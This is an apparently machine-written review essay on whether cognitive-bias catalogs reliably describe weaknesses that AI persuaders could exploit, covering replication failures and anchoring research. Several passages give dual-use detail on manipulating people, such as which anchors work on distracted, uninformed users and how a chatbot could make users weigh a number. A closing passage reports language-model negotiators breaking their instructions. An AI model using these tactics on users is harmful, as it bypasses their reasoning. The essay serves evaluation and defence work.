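# Cognitive bias catalogs as lists of weaknesses that AI persuaders could exploit

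## What bias catalogs are, and what it means to treat them as lists of vulnerabilities

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment or choice from a stated standard, such as logic, probability theory or consistency. *BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022), a paper on how AI systems might take account of human irrationality, reports that researchers have identified about 200 biases since the 1950s. A bias catalog lists these biases, usually with a definition and a typical experiment for each.

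People who worry about machine persuaders, meaning AI systems built or optimized to change what a person believes or does, have found a new use for these catalogs. Lists of the ways such a system might manipulate people (influence them by bypassing or degrading their reasoning) often take entries from the research on biases, such as anchoring, framing, default effects, and loss aversion. Google DeepMind's 2024 map of persuasive techniques draws on the same research. Using the entries this way assumes that a bias in the catalog is a weakness a machine can use. Whether that is true depends largely on how the entries got into the catalogs.

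### The 1974 research program

Much of the field descends from *Judgment under Uncertainty*, an article in *Science* by Tversky and Kahneman (1974). They argued that people estimate probabilities and quantities with a few heuristics, mental shortcuts that give a quick judgment from part of the available information. They described three. Representativeness is judging how likely a thing is to belong to a class by how closely it resembles the class. Availability is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Anchoring is starting from a number at hand, even one just spun on a wheel of fortune, and adjusting from there.

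One experiment shows how the method works. Participants read short personality sketches, supposedly of people drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and estimated the chance that each sketch described an engineer. Some were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. Bayes' rule, which governs how evidence should change a belief, determines how far apart their answers should be. The odds after reading a sketch equal the odds before reading it, multiplied by a factor for how much better the sketch fits an engineer than a lawyer. The sketch is the same in both conditions, so this factor cancels when one set of odds is divided by the other. The odds from participants told there were 70 engineers should therefore be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.44, times the odds from the others. In fact, the two sets of answers were nearly identical.

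The researchers wrote one of the sketches to give no information about the man's job, and participants who read it put the chance at one half, whatever the make-up of the group. People who saw no sketch used the proportions correctly and answered 0.7 or 0.3. So people can use base rates, but whether they do depends on what else the experimenter shows them. Anyone who wants to treat the bias as a weak point needs to know that condition as well as the bias's name.

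In another problem, 95 undergraduates had to judge which of two hospitals, a large one with about 45 births a day or a small one with about 15, recorded more days in a year on which over 60 percent of the babies were boys. The answer is the small hospital, because small samples stray further from the average. If each birth has an even chance of being a boy, the small hospital should record about 55 such days a year and the large one about 25. Of the undergraduates, 53 answered that the two would be about the same, 21 chose the large hospital and 21 chose the small one.

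In both experiments the error exists only relative to a standard, Bayes' rule in one and sampling theory in the other. Dimara, Franconeri and colleagues (2018), in *A Task-based Taxonomy of Cognitive Biases for Information Visualization*, contrast this with visual illusions, which can be checked with a ruler. Judgments and choices have to be checked against a theory of how people ought to reason, and theorists do not all accept the same one. Some researchers hold that the biases are real and have serious consequences, while others reply that shortcuts that fail in the laboratory can work well on complex problems outside it. Tversky and Kahneman themselves thought the heuristics were useful in general, and in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1983) they again described them as "highly economical and usually effective." If the standard is wrong for a given situation, a person who shows the bias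 may be reasoning well, in which case a persuader who plays on it is not bypassing their reasoning.

### How the findings became catalogs

Dimara and colleagues started from the longest general list they could find, Wikipedia's, which had 176 biases on 20 November 2017. For each entry, they looked for a paper that had tested the bias empirically, first in the data visualization literature, then in Wikipedia's references, and finally on the first page of Google Scholar results, starting with the most cited paper. They dropped 21 entries for which they found no source and added a few that Wikipedia had missed. They grouped the resulting 154 biases by what participants were doing when the bias appeared: estimating, deciding, assessing hypotheses, attributing causes, recalling, or reporting opinions, with a seventh group for the rest.

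This was more careful than most catalogs, though a bias still needed only one eligible paper to stay on the list. That is reasonable for a taxonomy meant to give chart designers ideas for further studies, but a bias could be included without anyone having repeated the published experiment.

Other compilers sorted much the same material differently. Buster Benson's Cognitive Bias Codex groups just over 180 entries under four problems the mind has to solve, such as too much information and the need to act fast. *A Framework for Studying Biases in Visualization Research* contrasts the codex with its own three levels: perceptual, action and social biases. Gulati and colleagues use five stages, from how information reaches a person to the final decision, and pick four biases for each.

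The arrangements differ because researchers don't agree on what causes biases. Dimara and colleagues found that most earlier taxonomies sorted biases by supposed cause and usually covered only 10 to 40 of them. To avoid the question of cause, they sorted their own by experimental task. Gulati and colleagues also warn that sorting by hypothesized source might mislead.

Without a theory, it is hard to tell where one entry ends and the next begins. Loss aversion, for example, is the tendency for a loss to weigh more in a choice than a gain of the same size. Researchers working for IARPA (2025), the US intelligence community's research agency, treated the endowment effect (people value a thing more once they own it) and gain/loss framing as variations of loss aversion. The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy, a security catalog, has separate pages for all three. The length of a catalog is therefore a poor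 measure of how many distinct weaknesses people have, and no theory predicts which entries are still missing.

### The vocabulary of computer security

The IARPA researchers call the biases they study "CogVulns," short for cognitive vulnerabilities. They want to know whether defenders can use biases to hinder human hackers. They gave people the established questionnaires alongside new versions set in cyber scenarios to see whether the biases also appear in that setting. In a related experiment, IARPA's contractors also count culture, emotional state and personality traits as cognitive vulnerabilities.

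The comparison appeals to security people generally. In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) recommended a scheme by Melton that describes the mind in five levels, including a "NeuroCompiler" and a "Mind Kernel." In the passage that Security Boulevard (2026) reprinted, Melton compares reflexes, which skip conscious evaluation, to a backdoor.

The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy takes the comparison furthest. Matthew Canham, a former supervisory special agent of the FBI, presented it in *Hacking Things That Think*, a 2024 talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas. The taxonomy then had over 350 entries, covering attacks on humans, AI systems and animals. Its alphabetical index lists anchoring, default bias, the framing effect and loss aversion alongside phishing and dumpster diving.

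Every entry follows a template modeled on databases of software flaws. Each has an identifier with a year and serial number, a layer, a mechanism, multipliers that strengthen or weaken the effect, examples and references. Layer 8 is the human layer, one above the seven layers that engineers use to describe computer networks. Each entry also has a maturity level, which grades the evidence in five steps: "Theoretical," "Proof-of-Concept," "Observed in the Wild," "In Common Use" and "Well-Established." The last requires both common use and good documentation that the technique works.

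The template also separates vulnerabilities, exploits and techniques, which bias catalogs tend not to distinguish. A vulnerability is a principle of mental processing that someone could use to their own advantage. An exploit is the mechanism that acts on the vulnerability, and a technique is the method for putting the exploit into practice. The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy compares them to a threaded hole, the bolt that fits it and the wrench that turns the bolt.

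The catalog entries on reciprocity include a vulnerability, an exploit and a technique. The vulnerability, *Reciprocity-Need for* (CAT-2022-223), is the social norm of returning favors. The exploit, *Reciprocation* (CAT-2021-012), is to offer a gift, a favor or a concession so that the target feels bound to give something back. One technique is the *Door-in-the-Face Technique* (CAT-2022-219), in which the persuader asks for something large, expects a refusal, then asks for the smaller thing they wanted from the start. The smaller request looks like a concession, so the target feels a pull to concede in turn.

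The first and last of these entries are graded "Well-Established," and their exploits are listed as "In Common Use." The references field is empty in all three, although the taxonomy's rules call for references wherever practical. The entry for *Loss Aversion* is fuller. It gives a phishing example and cites a 1991 economics article and a chapter on ransomware victims. Neither kind of entry has a field for effect size or failed replications.

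### Where the comparison is weak

A flaw in a program is present in every copy of the same version, so an exploit that works on one copy will usually work on another configured the same way. A bias, by contrast, is a tendency averaged over a group. In the hospital problem, a standard demonstration of bias, more than a fifth of the students answered correctly.

People also differ in ways that can reverse an effect. The door-in-the-face technique could backfire with people who think less concretely, according to research that the University of Texas at Austin announced in 2013. In a dissertation, White (2014) observed that little was known about when appeals to reciprocity work, and tested whether people who worry about scarce resources respond more to such appeals. Harvard's Program on Negotiation, in *The Door in the Face Technique*, cautions that the tactic may also lose force over time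 if people notice it.

Attackers often chain several exploits together to break into computers, but biases may not combine as well. In *Mental Firewall Breached*, 196 participants played a simplified game in which they chose whether to steal from bank accounts. The experimenters tried to sway them with anchors and with decoys, which are inferior options that make a similar option look better. The biases could influence choices, but the effects weakened when the experimenters triggered several at once.

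Biases are also harder to fix than software flaws, which a company can remove with a patch. Dimara and colleagues note that biases often persist in people who know about them and have trained to overcome them. *Influence Perception of Reciprocation*, an entry in MITRE's much-used catalog of attack patterns, lists only one mitigation, which is regular security training for employees. A complete fix would also be undesirable. Canham's project concedes that "vulnerability" is a misleading word because it suggests a weakness where there may be a useful function open to misuse. Reciprocity is one such function, and the project holds that society would dissolve without it.

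Biases can still be useful to a persuader. Someone who talks to many people only needs a tactic to work on average, and one that changes two decisions in every hundred changes 20,000 in a million conversations. The distinction between a vulnerability and an exploit is also worth keeping, because evidence that a tendency exists doesn't show that a persuader has a repeatable way to use it.

### Effect size, replication and publication bias

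The first thing to know about an average effect is its size. Suppose that people who read one message rate their support for a policy at 55 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who read another rate it at 50. The difference is 5 points. To compare studies that used different scales, researchers often divide the difference between two group means by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around the mean, to get Cohen's *d*. If the standard deviation here is 25, *d* is 5/25, or 0.2.

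That is a small effect. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of the first message gives a higher rating than a random reader of the second about 56 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. At a *d* of 0.8 the figure is about 71 percent, so the second message still gets the higher rating in nearly three comparisons out of ten.

A single study can produce a sizable *d* by luck. A replication checks the result by repeating the study's method with new participants. Replication is especially important because of publication bias, the tendency for statistically significant results to be published more often than null results. A result is statistically significant when a difference at least that large would rarely arise by chance if there were no effect. In a small study, only a large difference meets this standard. So if many teams run small studies of a weak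 effect and only the significant results are published, the average published effect will be well above the true one, even if no one cheated.

As early as 1974, Tversky and Kahneman reported that experienced researchers put too much faith in small samples, chose samples that were too small and "grossly overestimated the replicability" of their findings. Presumably, researchers who made the same mistakes ran some of the experiments behind the catalogs.

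### Three questions for each case

A catalog entry can fail as evidence about machine persuasion at several points, and three questions separate them.

1. Is the effect real, and how large is it? The best evidence comes from large replications and from analyses that correct for publication bias. A famous first experiment is weak evidence, however many catalogs repeat it.

2. Can a persuader trigger the effect through the channel it has, and does a real decision then change? A chatbot mostly has words, and many experiments relied on control over something else, such as the order of the options or the layout of a form. Many also measured answers to hypothetical questions. Gulati and colleagues add that it was unclear in 2022 whether the familiar biases appear at all, or with the same strength, when people deal with AI systems.

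3. Does the list cover what a persuader can do? Every entry might be accurate and the list could still omit the methods that work best. A bias catalog records departures from a standard of good reasoning, so it has no natural place for a persuader that wins people over with a great many factual claims, true or false. The 2026 draft of the Cognitive Attack Taxonomy's second version describes the catalog as "non-exhaustive." A developer who tests a system only for the listed tactics will not see the others.

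## Catalog entries that failed: priming, the identifiable victim and the hot hand

Catalog entries sometimes fail because researchers repeat the experiment with far more people and find no effect. Less often, they fail because someone checks the standard used to judge people's answers wrong and finds that the original researchers were partly mistaken.

### Thirteen effects in 36 samples

The best-known early test of this kind is Many Labs 1. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, put thirteen published effects into one short browser session and ran it with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Twenty-seven samples were in laboratories and 9 were online, and 25 of the 36 were in the United States. Each team agreed to recruit at least 80 people and follow the same script. The organizers picked effects that were quick to test, and mixed findings already known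 to replicate with others that few people had tried to repeat. Because they didn't choose the effects at random, we can't use the share that replicated to estimate what share of a whole catalog would.

In the anchoring test, participants saw a number that was clearly too high or too low, then estimated a quantity such as the height of Mount Everest. In the gain-loss framing test, they chose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One version described the sure option as saving 200 people and the other described it as letting 400 die, which is the same outcome.

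The money test involved priming, in which a passing cue is supposed to shift a later judgment. Participants answered demographic questions on a page whose background was either a faint picture of $100 bills or a version too blurred to recognize. They then answered eight questions about how strongly they endorsed the existing social system. In the original experiment, by Caruso and colleagues (2013), the people who saw the recognizable bills endorsed the system more.

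The table gives the effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) for eleven of the thirteen effects. The last column shows the share of samples in which the effect was statistically significant in the expected direction.

| Effect | Original *d* | Many Labs 1 *d* | Significant samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring (four questions) | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 | 100% |
| Asking whether to "allow" or "forbid" a speech | 0.65 | 1.96 | 97% |
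| Retrospective gambler's fallacy (a rare roll suggests many earlier rolls) | 0.69 | 0.61 | 83% |
| Gain-loss framing | 1.13 | 0.60 | 86% |
| Low or high answer scales | 0.50 | 0.49 | 67% |
| Same quotation, liked or disliked source | not available | 0.32 | 47% |
| Norm of reciprocity | 0.16 | 0.30 | 36% |
| Sunk costs (going to a game because the ticket cost money) | 0.23 | 0.27 | 50% |
| Imagined contact with an outgroup | 0.86 | 0.13 | 11% |
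| Flag priming | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0% |
| Money priming | 0.80 | −0.02 | 3% |

The other two effects concerned attitudes to mathematics, and both replicated. Anchoring was at least as strong as in the original study, framing was about half its original size, and money priming showed no effect. The original anchoring figure is an average over fifteen questions in a different design, so the increase means little. Later work has narrowed the conditions under which anchoring occurs and disputed what framing effects mean, but neither effect looks like a chance result. Klein and colleagues count ten successes in their abstract and eleven in their discussion. Imagined contact probably explains the difference, since its pooled effect was tiny but distinguishable from zero.

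The last column shows that a single replication can mislead. The pooled data showed a real sunk cost effect, yet half of the samples would have counted as failures on their own. Dropping a catalog entry after one small null result is the same mistake as adding one after one small positive result.

"Reciprocity" also refers to more than one effect. In the previous section, it meant returning a favor. The Many Labs version measured whether people were more willing to admit North Korean reporters to their own country if they had first answered a question about North Korea admitting reporters from theirs. This effect replicated, but that isn't evidence for the door-in-the-face technique, even though a catalog might list both under the same heading.

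Klein and colleagues expected that some effects might depend heavily on the sample, but they mostly did not. The choice of effect accounted for about 75 percent of the variation in effect sizes, and the choice of sample for about half of one percent. This makes it hard to defend money priming by saying that the researchers tested the wrong people. The results are much weaker evidence about what happens when the procedure changes, because the researchers deliberately kept it fixed.

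### How a weak effect gets a large published number

Publication bias alone can produce a fall like the one from 0.80 to −0.02. Suppose a tactic has a true effect of *d* = 0.2, and many teams each test it on two groups of 20 people. The standard error of their estimates is about √(1/20 + 1/20), or 0.316. With groups of this size, an estimate has to be about 2.02 standard errors from zero to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, which puts the threshold at about 2.02 × 0.316, or 0.64.

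A team that measures the effect perfectly, at 0.2, therefore gets a null result. Only about 9 teams in 100 will get an estimate above 0.64. If journals publish only those estimates, the published average will be about 0.80, four times the true effect.

Even if a tactic did nothing, two or three teams in 100 would still clear the bar by luck, and their average effect would be about 0.77. Someone who reads only the published studies could hardly tell a weak effect from none. The published figure also misleads the next team. If they expect an effect of 0.8, they will think about 25 people per group is plenty, but detecting a true effect of 0.2 four times in five takes about 390 per group.

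The original money-priming estimate, a *d* of 0.80, fits this pattern. Its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 1.54, which implies only about 15 people per group. With so few people, an observed effect below about 0.75 would not have been statistically significant. That doesn't prove that selection produced the published result, but the result was weak evidence from the start. Critics of nudge research have made a similar complaint (see the section on default effects).

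### What Many Labs 2 added

A larger successor, Many Labs 2 (2018), retested two findings from the heuristics-and-biases tradition. One was incidental anchoring, the claim that people's estimates shift toward a number that is merely in view, even when nobody asks them about it. In the original experiment, such a number shifted people's sales estimates with a *d* of 0.30. Many Labs 2 got 0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.09, according to FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, a page in a database of replications. Shanks and colleagues (2020) also found no significant effect of incidental numbers, although ordinary anchoring was still strong in their experiments. They concluded that people may have to think explicitly about the anchor for it to work.

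The other finding was Shafir's (1993) on choosing and rejecting. He offered people two options, one with striking good and bad features and one that was unremarkable in every way. He asked which option they would choose or which they would reject, and the shares picking the striking option under the two questions added up to more than 100%. They should add up to exactly 100%, because choosing one of two options means rejecting the other.

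Many Labs 2 tried one of Shafir's eight scenarios and did not find the effect. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, then repeated all eight and found it in two. Shafir and Cheek (2024) replied in a commentary, *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, that the replication used the same attributes as the original. This is normally a virtue, but the effect depends on people seeing certain features as clearly good or clearly bad, and those judgments can change over thirty years. If they have, the same words no longer test the same thing. The objection is reasonable, though it would also mean that a persuader can't copy the scenario from a catalog and expect it to work.

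### The identifiable victim

The identifiable victim effect is the supposed tendency to give more to one specific person in need than to many people described by statistics. An AI persuader could easily exploit such a tendency, since it would only need to tell a story.

Much of the identifiable victim effect's fame rests on *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). Experimenters approached people sitting alone in a university student center and paid them five one-dollar bills to fill in an unrelated survey. Each person then received a blank envelope and a letter inviting them to donate any of the $5 to Save the Children. Some letters listed facts, including that food shortages in Malawi were affecting more than three million children. Others had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and a promise that the money would go to her.

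In the first study, half of the 121 participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. Without the lesson, people who read the statistics gave $1.17 on average and those who read about Rokia gave $2.83. With the lesson, donations to Rokia dropped to $1.36, while donations to the statistical victims stayed about the same, at $1.26. In the third study, with 159 people, the averages were $1.14 for the statistics, $2.38 for Rokia's story and $1.43 for a letter that combined them.

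The donations were real, a strength that many bias experiments lack. But the four conditions of the first study had only about 30 people each. The letters also differed in several ways at once, because Rokia's included her name, her face and a promise that the money would reach her. A fourth study relied on priming. People who had just done arithmetic problems gave less to Rokia than people who had just written their feelings about words such as "baby."

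Small and colleagues pointed out that no one can say what the correct donation is, so the effect does not show that people give too much to individuals or too little to groups. The standard is consistency, which people can meet by giving less, as those who read the lesson did.

The wider evidence for the identifiable victim effect is weak. Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 effects from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which is a *d* of about 0.1. One of the largest experiments, with 12,802 participants, had a correlation of 0.004. Maier, Wong and Feldman later reanalyzed the same set, found moderate evidence of publication bias, and estimated an average correlation of 0.002 after correcting for it.

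Maier, Wong and Feldman also ran a preregistered replication of the Rokia studies. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* lists it as the only recorded attempt to replicate the paper, and as a failure. In the first Rokia study, the type of victim accounted for 6% of the variation in donations once the study's other factors were set aside (a partial eta squared of 0.06). In the replication, partial eta squared was 0.000, with an upper bound of 0.003.

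Some doubt remains because theirs was a conceptual replication, which tests the same idea with a somewhat different method. A close replication of another founding study, Kogut and Ritov (2005), also found no effect among 1,835 Americans, but the participants only imagined having $5 to give away. People may give imaginary money more freely, which could hide a difference that would appear in real donations. Still, the published research as a whole gives little reason to expect a large effect.

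Popular catalogs don't always reflect these failures. The Decision Lab's *Why are we more likely to offer help to a specific individual* explains the identifiable victim effect with Jimmy, a hungry boy whose story moves readers more than the plight of 26 million children. Its title presents the effect as a fact to be explained.

### The hot hand

Unlike the disputes over the other two entries, the dispute over the hot hand began with the arithmetic. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky (1985) surveyed 100 basketball fans, and 91 believed that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. They then examined shooting records and ran a controlled experiment with college players, but found no convincing sign that players shot better after a run of hits. They concluded that fans were seeing patterns in chance, and the "hot hand fallacy" became a textbook bias.

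For each player, they compared the share of shots that went in after a run of hits with the share that went in after a run of misses. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) showed that, contrary to intuition, these two shares should differ on average even if hits don't depend on earlier hits.

Their simplest example is a fair coin flipped three times. For each possible sequence, they calculate the share of heads among the flips that come right after a head.

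| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share that are heads |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | H, H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| THT | T | 0 |
| TTH | none | no share |
| TTT | none | no share |

All eight sequences are equally likely, but the last two have no flip that follows a head. Over the other six, the average share is (1 + 1/2 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0) ÷ 6, which is 5/12, or about 42 percent. The expected share of heads after a head is therefore below one half, even though the coin is fair and its flips are independent.

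The bias comes from averaging by sequence. The table contains eight flips that follow a head, and four of them are heads, so pooling all the flips gives exactly one half. Averaging by sequence gives HHH, where two flips follow a head and both are heads, the same weight as HTT, where only one flip follows a head and it is a tail. Sequences where heads cluster therefore count for too little.

The bias gets smaller in longer sequences and larger when the researcher looks at longer streaks. For 100 flips of a fair coin, the expected share of heads is about 46 percent after three heads in a row and about 54 percent after three tails. A player whose shots are as random as coin flips should therefore appear to do about 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky had treated equal hit rates after hits and misses as the mark of chance, but with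 the bias corrected, equal rates are a sign of a hot hand. Miller and Sanjurjo found evidence of a hot hand when they adjusted the data from the original experiment.

The proof is easy to check, and the argument since has mostly been about what follows from it. One reply is that fans can be right that streaks exist and still exaggerate them. In the 1985 survey, fans guessed that a player who makes half his shots would make 61 percent after a hit and 42 percent after a miss, a very large gap. Another reply, from Ritzwoller and Romano (2022), is that measuring the effect properly would take much more data. They reexamined the shooting experiment with methods that account for testing many players at once, and found strong evidence of streaks for only one shooter.

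So the original claim, that fans believe in a hot hand that does not exist, no longer has the support it seemed to have. A milder version, that fans overrate a real but modest effect, may well be true. The difference matters to anyone listing belief in streaks as a vulnerability. If a salesperson points to a fund manager's run of good years, whether the customer is wrong to be swayed depends on how well such runs predict future performance in that market.

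### What a false entry costs, and what a failure leaves open

We don't know how many other entries would fail. When researchers retested 274 positive claims from social and behavioral science papers published between 2009 and 2018, they got a statistically significant result in the same pattern as the original for 55 percent. Those claims weren't drawn from bias catalogs, but a compiler who accepts an entry on the strength of one published paper has no reason to expect a much better rate.

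A list of AI manipulation mechanisms inherits these errors. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot for ten listed tactics, three of which don't influence anyone. The chatbot will look harmless on those three however manipulative it is, so its overall score will make it seem safer than it is. Testing those three also uses participants and money that could have gone to testing tactics that work. False entries cause false alarms too. A filter built to catch appeals to identifiable victims would flag many ordinary charity letters, and if the effect is close to zero, it would protect almost no one.

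People may still be vulnerable to tactics that resemble a failed entry. The identifiable victim effect is a difference in how much two appeals raise, so even if Rokia's story raises no more than the statistics do, both may still raise money. People who read only the statistics gave more than a dollar out of five. A chatbot could also tell a story at length, answer questions about it and adapt it to the listener. The letters couldn't do that, so experiments with them can't rule out that a chatbot's story would persuade people.

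A null result does not always rule out an effect large enough to be useful to a persuader. The interval for incidental anchors reached 0.09. If half of a large audience would buy a product anyway, and readiness to buy follows a bell curve, a shift of that size would add between three and four buyers per hundred people. Money priming has less room for a useful effect, because its upper limit in Many Labs 1 was 0.04.

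The persuader can also change the procedure. A number in the background seems to have little effect, but Shanks and colleagues found that anchoring still worked when people had to think about the number. A chatbot can make a user do this by asking whether the right price is higher or lower than that number.

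## Anchoring: a strong effect with narrow conditions

In the best-known anchoring experiment, described in Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article, participants spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100, which the experimenters had rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. Participants first answered a comparison question about whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65.

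Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) measured such results with an anchoring index, the difference between the two groups' estimates divided by the difference between the two anchors. For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors.

The wheel's number carries no information about the United Nations, so the correct anchoring index here is 0, and anything above that is an error. The experiment therefore demonstrates a bias clearly, but it is an odd model for persuasion because persuaders don't usually tell people that their numbers are random.

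### Why a number might pull an estimate

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor and move away from it but stop as soon as they reach a number that seems plausible. Someone who finds anything between 25 and 45 percent plausible will stop at 25 if the anchor is 10 and at 45 if the anchor is 65.

Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, proposed that selective recall explains anchoring. When people decide whether the figure is above or below 65 percent, they look for facts that would fit a figure near 65. Those facts are still fresh in their minds when they make their own estimate.

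Frederick and Mochon suggested that the anchor distorts the response scale. To someone who has just thought about 10 percent, 30 percent looks like a lot. If they believe that a fair number of African countries belong to the UN, they will then choose a lower figure to express that belief, although the belief hasn't changed.

A persuader would care which of these explanations is right. If an anchor brings supporting facts to mind, the person may form a new belief and act on it. If it only changes how they use the scale, they will give a different number but behave as they would have anyway.

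The evidence does not settle how anchoring works. If people adjust step by step, those with more time should end up further from the anchor, but Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found no effect of time in four studies with 898 people. They also think other researchers' experiments have falsified selective recall. Yet *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study of 1,968 people, found patterns that fit adjustment fairly well and selective recall less well. Its results also fit the idea that anchors have a stronger effect when people have only a vague idea of the answer. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, concluded from eye movements that both processes occur. Without an agreed theory, we have to rely on experiments to know when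 an anchor will work.

Those experiments test three claims that catalogs often list under one name: that anchors shift factual estimates after an explicit comparison, that they shift what people will pay, and that they work even when nobody draws attention to them.

### Factual estimates after a comparison

Anchoring is strongest and most dependable when people compare a quantity with a number and then estimate the quantity. Every sample in Many Labs 1 showed the effect. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis by Schley and Weingarten, combined 2,601 effects from across the field and found an average Hedges' *g* (Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples) of 0.825 (95% CI 0.765 to 0.884). The average remained large after adjustment for publication bias.

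*The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2022) compiles raw data, some of it from unpublished studies, covering 88,914 estimates that 21,359 people made on 412 questions. Anchoring effects did not differ between published and unpublished studies, or between preregistered studies and the rest, which is support that money priming and the identifiable victim effect lack.

The effect varies around this average, and about 94 percent of the variation among the results in Schley and Weingarten's meta-analysis reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Effects were smaller or absent when the anchor was merely in view, when it was random, when it measured something other than the quantity being estimated (a length before a price, for example), or when participants had an incentive or some training against the bias.

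The metastudy is a better guide to causes because it varied such features on purpose, whereas studies in a meta-analysis differ in many ways at once. Anchors had larger effects when they were more extreme or when people considered them while their minds were busy with something else. The effects were smaller when anchors seemed to reveal less about the answer or when people felt they knew the subject well. Incentives made little or no difference, so the weaker effects in studies that used them may have another cause.

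A persuader would therefore do best with an extreme but relevant-looking number, put to a distracted person who knows little about the subject. Identifying people who are especially susceptible to anchoring would be much harder. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues analyzed more than 50,000 estimates and could not measure a person's susceptibility reliably. A person strongly swayed by one anchor may barely respond to the next, and on average, personality and ability predict almost nothing about susceptibility. A chatbot would gain more from finding out which subjects a user is unsure about than from building a psychological profile.

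Published effects also tend to exaggerate what a persuader can gain. Many experiments compare a high anchor with a low one, but a persuader uses one anchor, and the alternative is usually no anchor. In a meta-analysis of legal decisions, such as damages and prison terms, the average *d* was 0.91 in studies without a control group and 0.58 in studies with one, according to a summary by Palo Alto University. The meta-analysis also found signs of possible publication bias.

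### What people will pay

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) made the bolder claim that an arbitrary number can change how much someone values a thing. They asked people whether they would buy products such as a bottle of wine at a price taken from the last two digits of their social security number, then asked the most they would pay. People whose digits were in the top fifth offered between 2.16 and 3.46 times as much as people in the bottom fifth, depending on the product. Later choices were consistent with these first valuations, so the researchers called the pattern "coherent arbitrariness."

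That experiment had 55 participants. In other experiments, the same researchers asked how much people would need to be paid to listen to unpleasant sounds. Their effects for unfamiliar goods like these averaged more than one standard deviation. When Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the sound experiment with 116 people, they found a *g* of 0.22.

Economists at the University of Amsterdam then tested 316 students using an anchor that nobody could mistake for a clue to the item's value. Each student rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce the anchor, a price between €0 and €9.90. They said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, then named the lowest price they would accept. To give students a reason to answer honestly, the experimenters drew another price at random and bought the bottle only if that price met the student's minimum. Students with anchors in the upper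 half asked for €6.07 on average, and those in the lower half asked for €5.79. The difference was not statistically significant, even though the sample was large enough that the test would almost certainly have detected a sizable effect.

The Amsterdam economists also pooled earlier experiments with real payments. When participants could see that the anchor was random, it had no effect on what they would pay or accept. When the anchor was informative about the price, or seemed to be, the effect was substantial, and stronger for unfamiliar goods. About a third of the participants in a 1999 study by Chapman and Johnson said they had thought social security digits were informative, even though the digits look random to an experimenter. The null result for openly random anchors is precise, but it comes from only two papers.

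Other work supports the distinction. *Not all anchors are created equal* (Sugden, Zheng and Zizzo, 2013) found that anchors affected the value people put on familiar products only when the experimenters framed the number as a plausible price. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of what people would pay or accept. It found a moderate effect, smaller than the early reports suggested and larger for anchors that weren't random.

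People whose estimates move toward a stated price may be treating it as evidence. If a shop says that a coat normally costs $400, a customer who knows little about coats has some reason to think it is a good one. If the shop invented the figure, it deceived the customer, but the customer's reasoning may have been sound. A catalog entry that attributes the same sale to an irrational pull toward arbitrary numbers misidentifies the weakness.

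### Numbers that are merely present

The incidental anchoring effect that failed to replicate in Many Labs 2 comes from Critcher and Gilovich (2008). They argued that diners would pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17.

In *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers’ Price Estimations?*, Shanks and colleagues also found no effect of incidental anchors. They did find an effect with the standard anchoring procedure, so inattentive participants or an insensitive measure are unlikely to explain the failure.

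Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* notes one more favorable result, a small effect (*d* of about 0.2) in records of 1,477 classic-car auction sales. But bidders have reasons to consider other prices, so this only weakly supports the claim that a number in a restaurant's name matters. A developer who wants to stop a chatbot from anchoring users can probably ignore stray numbers and focus on those the chatbot asks users to think about.

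### Opening offers

Besides asking the comparison question, a chatbot can choose an extreme figure and explain why it is relevant. Bargaining is an obvious place to try this. Orr and Guthrie's *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation* combined studies of simulated negotiations and found that opening demands and offers significantly affected the final deal.

Language models already use anchoring when they bargain. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), which compared AI negotiators with humans, GPT-4.1-nano anchored and then conceded gradually 50 percent of the time, GPT-4o-mini 34 percent, and humans 18 percent. The models did not necessarily use this strategy well, since some of them, acting as sellers, revealed the lowest price they would accept early on, against their instructions. These were small models even in 2025, so their mistakes are weak evidence of what stronger ones would do.

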